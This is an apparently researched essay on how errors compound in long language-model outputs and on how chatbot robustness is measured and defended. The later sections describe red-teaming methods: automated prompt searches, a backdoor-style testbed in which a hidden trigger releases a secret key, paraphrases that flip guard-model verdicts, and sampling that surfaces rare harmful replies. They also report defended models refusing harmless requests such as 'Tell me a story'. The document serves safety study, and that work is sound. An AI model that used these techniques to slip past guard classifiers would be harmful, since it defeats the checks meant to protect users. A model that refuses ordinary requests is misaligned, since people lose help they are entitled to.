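In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. For example, it might learn to steer from recordings of a driver. Teacher forcing is a case of behavior cloning, the simplest imitation learning method. Here the expert is the human writer, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Ross and Bagnell proved the classic bound for this method, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the states the expert visits, averaged over T steps, and let each step cost at most 1. Then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

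Until its first mistake, the learner is in states that the expert would also have reached, so the probability of a mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After that mistake, the learner may be in states that never came up in training and may be wrong at every remaining step, for a total of at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

Errors do accumulate this quickly in some tasks. For example, suppose a learner has to repeat the previous symbol, 0 or 1, and copies it wrongly with probability 0.001. One error makes every later symbol wrong until a second error reverses it. The expected number of wrong symbols is 4.7 over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, nearly four times as many. If the learner always saw the correct previous symbol, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

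Ross and colleagues also give a bound that grows only linearly with T, under two conditions. The error rate ε must hold in the states that the learner visits, and a single wrong action must add at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. This bound can be derived by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement changes the cost only if the learner's action differs from the expert's, and then it adds at most u.

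Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), is designed to meet the condition on ε. In each of many rounds, the learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the data collected so far. But DAgger cannot make u small. If a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

For text, u depends partly on the scoring rule. A chatbot might write that dark moles never need attention, then correct itself and tell the patient to see a doctor. Many readers would accept that reply, but it still counts as wrong if the rule is that any falsehood makes a reply wrong.

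### The argument that long texts must fail

A simpler and more pessimistic argument became popular in 2023, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token is independently wrong with probability e, the probability that n tokens contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

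This treats every token as equally important. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes instead that only k of the n tokens are decisive, with an error rate of their own:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If 50 of the 1,000 tokens are decisive, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and errors elsewhere do no harm, the chance of success is 95%. Some evidence suggests that single tokens can matter this much. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that results on arithmetic in unusual number bases improved by up to 60% when a reply was forced to open with a word such as "Okay", which tends to start a style of reasoning with more checking.

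The reply works only if the number of decisive tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text. If one token in twenty is always decisive, a text of 20,000 tokens has 1,000 decisive tokens, and the chance of success is back at 37%. How k grows probably depends on the task. A long essay may have only a few decisive tokens, while nearly every digit in a long calculation is decisive.

The argument also assumes that the model never recovers from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this as a condition called monotonicity, under which adding tokens to two texts can never bring them closer together. The condition is reasonable for a digital signature, where one wrong character makes the signature invalid, but it excludes cases where a chatbot corrects itself later in the text.

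Calculating the chance of an error-free text doesn't require errors to be independent. By the chain rule, that chance depends only on the error rate at each step given that all earlier steps were right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. If these rates hold throughout, 50 steps are error-free with probability 0.969⁵⁰, or 21%. Independent errors with the same long-run average, 3.3%, would give 19%. Clustering therefore makes error-free texts slightly more common and concentrates errors in the remaining texts. The formula fails if the error rate changes as the text gets longer.

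*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that (1 − p)ⁿ fits certain carrying errors in long additions for some models. But *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examined five papers often cited for steep decay and found that several do not fit the formula. In one, accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit. The formula is too optimistic here, since the number of digit products rises only from 9 to 16 and a constant error rate would therefore predict roughly 39%.

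Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task. He has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing tasks of different lengths cannot settle this. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The risk on each task never changes, but 30% of all runs fail in the first hour and only 24% of the remaining runs fail in the second, because the remaining runs are mostly on the easier tasks.

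### A bound in which length does not appear

The strongest theoretical reply concerns the log loss, the loss used in pretraining. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a learner that minimizes it falls short of the expert's expected score by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of complete example texts, |Π| is the number of models the learner can choose from, and R is the highest total score a text can get. With 10,000 texts, a million candidate models, δ = 0.01 and scores from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 100,000.

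The proof compares whole texts. The expert and the learner produce the same text until the first token on which they differ, so the probability that they ever differ is the same whichever of them generates the text. The bound already counts one difference as the loss of the entire score, so what the learner does after a mistake doesn't affect it. A longer text offers more chances to differ, but it also contains more evidence about which model is right.

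The theorem is consistent with (1 − e)ⁿ. At a fixed error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token text still has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Under the theorem, however, the rate need not stay fixed, because training on longer texts can lower it in proportion to their length.

It also needs strong assumptions. One of the candidate models must match the expert exactly. The model must use the same parameters at every position, as language models do, because otherwise ln |Π| grows with length. The total score must stay bounded, which holds for one verdict per text but not if every token adds to the score. The bound above also requires an expert who always continues a given text in the same way, and human writers don't. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound that shrinks as 1/√n. This bound is still independent of length for one verdict per text, but if every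 token adds to the score, the number of texts required can grow with the square of the length.

The most doubtful assumption for models of web text is that some available model matches the expert exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that without this assumption, even if some available model is close to the expert, next-token training can pick one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has this worst case, including those used in DAgger-style training. Another estimator avoids it but is computationally impractical. These worst-case results don't establish how large the error is in real models.

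### Do models err more after seeing their own mistakes?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task in which every step is easy. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

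To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of each model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as right if it added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

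This is better evidence than a correlation between successive errors, such as the 3.1% and 8.9% above, which could arise because hard steps come in groups. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text the way it began, and text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them.

Inherited errors are a separate problem, and they can do great damage even if every later step is right. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a 400-step ledger, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval then raised one of the model's past counts by ten, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

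Newer models make such errors too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) sorted the failures of several models in long data analyses. The share that involved losing track of earlier work ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. The most common of these failures were steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong earlier result.

### What reasoning before answering changes

In Sinha and colleagues' test, Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. The thinking models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of likely continuations. Their reasoning from earlier turns was also missing from the context, and their new reasoning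 rarely referred to earlier answers, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains the result.

Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Even the largest models tested could not add more than six numbers per turn with 80% accuracy without reasoning. When they could reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and current ones can probably do more.

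*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) sets a stricter test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a 128-bit fingerprint of a text, by calling simple tools 196 times and carrying four large numbers from call to call. One wrong digit makes the result wrong. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer on one provider's servers, 21 were right, which corresponds to about 99.75% reliability per call. But another 71 sessions, some of them aborted development runs, gave no answer. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 62% to 20%.

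In this test, unlike Sinha and colleagues', the model needed its earlier reasoning. When Pai and Xian removed it from the context, success fell sharply. Moving the same words into the model's visible messages did not help, so the usual format of a model's reasoning seems to matter as well as the content.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two Qwen models pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked, and then swapped the written reasoning. In at most two of more than 100 pairs, changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered whether the model moved the file. Written reasoning can therefore override the history, which can prevent an error when the history is misleading but cause one when the reasoning is wrong.

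More reasoning does not always make a model more accurate. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a Qwen3 model scored 58.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and would have scored 91.7% if it had stopped reasoning at the best moment. The second figure exaggerates what is achievable, because finding that moment requires knowing the right answer, and because the figure includes answers that the model reached by luck and then dropped. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested decisions whose consequences appear only much later in a task. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2.

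Thinking models recover from some mistakes, so the premise that models never recover is false. On tasks that reward step-by-step work, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models. On one set of visual puzzles, however, they recovered only 23% of the time.

### Training on the model's own text

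To repair this, DAgger suggests letting the model write, having an expert supply the right continuation of each flawed draft, and training on the result. For text, the expert must be a person or a stronger model that can continue well from a bad sentence. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own writing, but it needs only a score for the finished text. The stable accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models is encouraging, though it does not isolate the effect of this kind of training. Rohatgi and colleagues' result also limits what token-by-token correction can guarantee if the model cannot match its teacher.

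### Checking against something outside the text

If a checker catches 90% of errors as they happen and the model fixes them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per token, and the probability that a 1,000-token output contains none rises from 37% to 90%.

Models often check their own output poorly. Sinha and colleagues asked models to verify their running total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's remaining errors may be harder for it to detect.

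Outside information works better. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 corrupted runs returned to the right number within two steps. This required a program that could supply the correct answer, which is easy to build for counting but hard to build for medical advice.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic correction, a note that named the error and gave the right value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued 319 half-finished tasks in which another model had entered a wrong value in a table. They got 66% of the next few entries right with this note and 51% with an uninformative note of the same length.

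Evidence of an error helps only if the model acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence.

### Starting from a clean context

If old mistakes cause new ones, the simplest remedy is to remove them from the context. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, the models stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the model can continue from the latest total alone, but it does not correct a total that is already wrong.

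Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the idea to its limit. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The program sampled several answers and accepted one as soon as it was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, the chance of getting all s moves right is at least

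(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ,

provided the samples are independent. With p = 0.999, this is practically zero for k = 1, about 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. The team used k = 3 and completed the puzzle without an error.

Voting helps only if the samples do not all make the same mistake. The program discarded overlong and badly formatted answers because they were wrong more often and the same steps tended to go wrong repeatedly. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, and the position on the board contains everything the next move depends on. A conversation with a patient has no such compact state. Voting on free text would also need a function to decide which replies count as the same vote.

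Hiding a model's earlier error from it can even make its next output worse. In the same 319 tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues edited the record to show the agent entering the right value, while the table still held the wrong one. The models then got 44% of the next entries right, compared with 50% with the unedited record. The wrong entry was usually one they were supposed to fix, and because the edited record listed it as done, they had little reason to look at it again.

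Returning to an earlier point also has limits. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

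## What does adversarial robustness mean without a correct label or a limit on changes?

A language model can fail on text it generated itself, even without an attacker. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and its standard definition comes from image classification.

### The label, the perturbation set and the loss

Mądry and colleagues train image classifiers to minimize the average loss under the worst change δ in an allowed set S: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]. In adversarial training, a program searches for harmful changes, trains the model on the altered inputs, and repeats.

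Suppose x is a photograph of a melanoma, and the perturbation set S lets every color value change by up to 8/255 of its range. The label y stays "melanoma" under all these changes. The loss L measures the error as a number that a search program can increase step by step. If the worst allowed change lowers the probability of "melanoma" from 0.80 to 0.30, the log loss rises from 0.22 to 1.20, and the average uses 1.20 as this example's loss.

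A low value of the objective guarantees robustness on most photographs. If the worst-case loss on a photograph is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every allowed change, so none of them can alter the classifier's answer. Because the loss is never negative, an average worst-case loss of 0.07 means that an allowed change can alter the answer on at most about 10% of photographs (0.07/0.69).

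This reasoning depends on the true maximum, and an attack finds only a lower bound on it. Mądry and colleagues searched from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and ended at similar losses every time. This suggests, but does not prove, that their search came close to the maximum.

None of the three parts applies directly to a chatbot. Many replies to the patient are acceptable, and a change to her question may call for a different reply. There is usually no perturbation set, because researchers almost always let the adversary write any prompt, as Rando and colleagues observe. Some also let the adversary modify the model itself.

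Text generation also lacks a loss function that measures harm. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asks what function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough for an automated search for attacks, which needs a quantity that changes gradually. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as the probability of one specific harmful reply, but a model that is unlikely to give that reply may still give the same content in other words.

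### From "still a cat" to "never harmful"

The two kinds of robustness are different statements:

- Classifier: for every x and every δ in S, f(x + δ) = y(x).
- Text generator: for every x, H(reply to x) = 0.

Here y(x) is the correct label of the original input, and H is the judge that returns 1 for harmful text. The first property depends on the input. A slightly altered photograph of a cat must still get the label "cat", but if a dog replaces the cat, the correct label changes too, so a different output is not an error. Researchers needed a limit on changes to exclude such cases. The second property does not depend on the input. Rando and colleagues point out that if harmful text should never appear, no limit on the prompt is meaningful.

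Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define or test whether a model will never reveal dangerous knowledge, because the same knowledge can take many forms. They are replying to researchers who think the problem is easier when a model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not find the right answer for every input. Rando and colleagues also note that some violations are trivial. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model reveals nothing new.

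A model that refuses every request has the second property. To rule out such a model, we also have to measure usefulness, which depends on the input because a useful reply has to suit the question. Whether a reply is harmful often depends on the input too. "Your mole is harmless" is a dangerous reply only if the patient's mole might not be, and the clinic may send test results to the patient but not to her employer. The input-independent version fits best where a text would be harmful whoever asked for it, but such texts are a small part of a clinic's concerns.

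### What the limit on changes was good for

Real adversaries have no reason to limit themselves to tiny pixel changes. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, since a classifier that fails within a small perturbation set also fails within any larger one. The limit was useful mainly because teams that tested defenses on the same images with the same limit could compare their results.

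This also made a lack of progress visible. Carlini shows that accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs rose steadily until 2020 and barely improved over the next four years. By his count, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the subject in a decade. He thinks text may be easier to defend than images, because it has far fewer possible inputs, but that it will be much harder to know whether a defense works. Evaluations tailored to particular defenses have overturned the reported success of many, including more than 50 published at leading conferences.

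The limit on changes also gave researchers a way to check their tests. Without the limit, an adversary can replace the photograph with one of something else, so every defense should fail, and one that survives suggests that the test is faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains that this check does not work for language models. Automated attacks with no limit on the prompt often failed even against undefended models, so a failed attack could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was weak.

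### Simpler objectives and what they might miss

Schwinn and colleagues propose giving up some realism to make results comparable again. One suggestion is to test narrow kinds of harm separately, because a program can detect slurs far more reliably than harm in general. Separate tests also avoid mistaking a model's design choices for a lack of robustness. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models were never trained to avoid it and do it without any attack.

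Another suggestion is to test attacks on an artificial goal instead of harmful output. Developers could train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists and could check for success without a judge. They could compare search methods by how often each one obtains the key.

The main objection to using artificial problems, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that good results on them may create a false sense of security. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when colors or weather conditions changed. People, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewordings could get past the safety training of leading models. Real products also combine a model with filters and monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

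The pixel limit was useful because resisting small pixel changes was a necessary condition for broader robustness, and the proposals differ in how well they preserve this property. A model that can be made to write slurs is not harmless, so resisting such attempts is necessary for harmlessness. Resisting an adversary who may add only a limited number of words is necessary too. But a model that reveals an artificial key might still refuse to help build a weapon, and the reverse is also possible. The key test is therefore better suited to measuring attacks than to measuring a model's safety. Rando and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, that papers should state whether they study a real security problem or aim at scientific understanding, and that papers aiming at understanding should use formal, well-defined problems.

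### Does robustness improve with scale?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of how robustness changes with scale. It mostly turned language models into classifiers, because this gave "an unambiguous notion of attack success". An attack succeeded if the model classified an example correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This definition assumes that the attack leaves the true label unchanged. The design of two of the six classification tasks guaranteed that, and the team checked a random sample by hand for the other four.

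The models came from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Increasing their size alone did not reliably make them harder to attack. On movie reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

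Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for training. For every model size they studied, the attacker's computation grew more slowly than the defender's. If it grew with the square root of the defender's, for instance, a defender who used four times as much would only double the amount the attacker needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates from one kind of defense on tasks such as spam detection.

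Robustness also carried over only partly to attacks the models had not seen in training. Larger models resisted a moderately different attack better, but no model reliably resisted the most different one.

The study included one generation task, in which a judge decided whether Qwen2.5 models had answered harmful questions. Larger models were consistently more robust on this task, perhaps because these versions had already had safety training. One task and one family of models are weak evidence that the results for classifiers apply to chatbots.

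### Adversarial training for text generators

Searching for harmful prompts word by word is too slow to repeat throughout training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead alter the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. They minimize

−E [ log f(y | x + δ) − log f(ŷ | x + δ) ],

where x is a harmful request, ŷ is a harmful reply to it, and y is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The change δ moves each token's vector by at most a small distance ε, in whatever way makes ŷ most likely. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.

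This provides substitutes for all three missing parts. The refusal serves as the label, the small distance defines a perturbation set, and the two log probabilities provide a loss. The substitutes are imperfect because most altered vectors match no token, so no user could type them, and users can write completely different prompts that lie far outside the set.

Training on altered vectors nevertheless made models more robust to attacks in ordinary text, and it took at least 299 times less computation than an earlier method that trained on text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains this result. In a simplified model, a bound on the error under text attacks gets smaller as training allows larger changes to the vectors.

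One of Xhonneux and colleagues' models resisted every attack in their main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. Even if those requests were a random sample, zero successes out of 40 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of 7%.

A larger ε made models more robust but less capable on ordinary tasks. A model trained with the earlier method refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this because they did not use a chat format. Xhonneux and colleagues' models refused far fewer harmless requests but were also sensitive to phrasing.

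Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a network's internal activations. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticizes it for needing at least 150,000 examples and sometimes making models much less useful. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient version that works without retraining all of a model's parameters.

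The choice of starting prompts for training is a more basic problem. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two sources of error. A program may fail to find the worst change near a training prompt, or the training prompts may not cover the ways people write. They argue that earlier methods dealt only with the first. Their method, DAT, adds varied prompts written by a generative model and then alters the embeddings of those prompts too.

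They tested 100 harmful behaviors with five attacks and counted a behavior as broken if any attack succeeded. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the results were:

| Training | Behaviors broken by any attack | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 66.0% |
| Altered embeddings | 88% | 46.4% |
| Altered internal activations | 94% | 44.4% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% |

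The combined attacks succeeded against the undefended model on every behavior, so they were at least strong enough to pass the basic check that Schwinn and colleagues found missing. On XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution (last column), all three defenses made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from one of the five attacks, which generates its prompts with the same method used to produce DAT's training data. Against the other four, DAT and plain embedding training performed about equally well, with attack success rates of at most 8% and 13% respectively. The experiment therefore supports the claim that coverage matters, but does not show that DAT would do as well against an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

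Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on the true distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the generated and real prompt distributions differ by an average total variation distance of 0.05, the risks under the two distributions differ by at most 0.10. Nobody can measure the distance between the distributions, because nobody knows the true one. The bound also applies only to average loss, and an adversary can choose a prompt that hardly anyone else would write.

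Other work reweights the training examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the average loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. This gives the hardest examples more weight, but it cannot add prompts that the data lack.

### One prompt, many replies

So far, the adversary chooses a prompt and the model either fails or does not. But a chatbot normally draws its reply at random, so even a fixed prompt has a probability of failure:

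p(x) = P( H(Y) = 1 ), where Y is a random reply to x.

Many evaluations test only the greedy reply, which the program builds by taking the most likely token at each step. This reply can be safe even when p(x) is large. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the greedy reply was safe, but 3 of 16 sampled replies were harmful. If the true rate is 3/16, another 16 sampled replies have a 96% chance of including at least one that is harmful.

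*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the standard binomial confidence bound to limit p(x), the probability that a random reply to prompt x is harmful. If none of n sampled replies is harmful, then with 95% confidence p(x) is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 0.29% for 1,024 replies but 95% for one, so a single safe reply rules out almost nothing. If 3 of 16 replies are harmful, the bound is about 42%.

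They applied the method to a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy replies suggested that it had forgotten them, but sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the probability of a correct answer was above 10%. A high upper bound does not prove a high rate, because it also reflects the limited number of samples. In tests on harmful requests, the sampled replies of all three models were more toxic on average than their greedy replies.

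Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took this much further by sampling 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful reply:

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
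| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful replies to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

With this many samples, rare errors by the judge matter. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. But the actual judge flagged nothing for 82% of requests to Olmo, so its errors probably don't account for most of the increase in the Llama and Qwen models.

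Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To correct for the difference, they weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe one. If 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe model are harmful, with an average ratio of 0.0002, the estimated rate for the real model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. At that rate, ordinary sampling with 500 replies would usually find no harmful reply. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, it requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single-turn requests and models that do not reason before answering.

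A precise estimate of the risk of a harmful reply to one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk for another with the same meaning. In one experiment, a language model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, none meant to get around safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest paraphrase.

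Angell and colleagues therefore also estimate the risk across many prompts. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of harm above 1%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one.

The formula assumes that new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. Angell and colleagues met this condition in their test by randomly dividing 7,725 paraphrases of the same 309 requests between evaluation and "deployment", and their forecasts were accurate. An adversary who tries different wordings until one works does not draw prompts at random.

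## Does adding a safety classifier bring back a fixed label set?

Most of these estimates depended on a judge that sorted replies into harmful and harmless. Developers use a similar classifier, called a guard model, in their products. It reads a prompt or a reply and returns a probability that it is unsafe, and the product blocks anything above a threshold. The chatbot still writes open-ended text, but its guard is an ordinary classifier with two labels, so researchers can again measure its calibration and count its errors.

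Adding a safety classifier restores the fixed label set but not the other classifier assumptions. People disagree about which texts are unsafe, so a text may have no agreed correct label. The classifier has to handle anything the chatbot can read or write, including text an adversary has chosen. If it checks a reply while the chatbot is writing, it makes many decisions about that reply instead of one.

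### Same meaning, different verdict

Rewording a reply without changing its meaning should not change its label. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six open guard models from three families. One guard gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, it would block the second refusal.

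In the main test, a language model paraphrased many replies, and a reply counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite label. Among replies that a guard had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% flipped, compared with between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, among those it had confidently rated unsafe. The higher rates are probably based on few replies, since figures such as 35.71% and 53.12% match 5/14 and 17/32.

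Some of the flips may also be correct, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human raters agreed with 64% of its "same meaning" verdicts. A very strict confidence cutoff raised this to 92%, but the model then recognized only about 7% of the true paraphrases. One published example turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still allows authorized people in.

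To make the guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos trained them to give all paraphrases of a reply the same target score. Using the average score as the target made flips rare, but it pushed scores toward "safe" and lowered accuracy, so they chose a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest. This lowered the average flip rate for all six guards, for example from 45% to 25% for the larger LLaMA Guard. In styles missing from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk, confidently unsafe replies flipped less often for every guard, but confidently safe ones flipped more often for three of the six.

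The training also changed calibration, which it did not target. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels:

| Guard model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 68.7% | 72.0% | 0.283 | 0.185 |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 72.5% | 74.5% | 0.256 | 0.183 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 0.047 | 0.089 |
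| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 80.8% | 82.9% | 0.087 | 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.0% | 49.1% | 0.483 | 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 47.7% | 49.1% | 0.483 | 0.444 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that calibration improved by up to 40%, but these figures show at most 35%, and both Granite models got worse. ShieldGemma became more consistent, but its labels still differed from the human labels about half the time.

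They also report that temperature scaling alone reduced flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. That number is misleading because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it changed no verdicts. The rate can only have fallen because scaling changed which replies count as ambiguous, probably by moving many stable ones into the ambiguous range.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

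Before this training, the larger Granite model agreed with 81% of the human labels and the larger ShieldGemma with 48%. With only two labels, the two guards must disagree on at least 33% of the replies. Some of this disagreement may come from different policies rather than mistakes, because each developer has its own list of prohibited content.

Developers also revise their policies and thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Some of the earlier blocks may have been errors under any policy, and others may have resulted from the policy or threshold the company had chosen. Either way, error rates measured before the change no longer apply to the guard.

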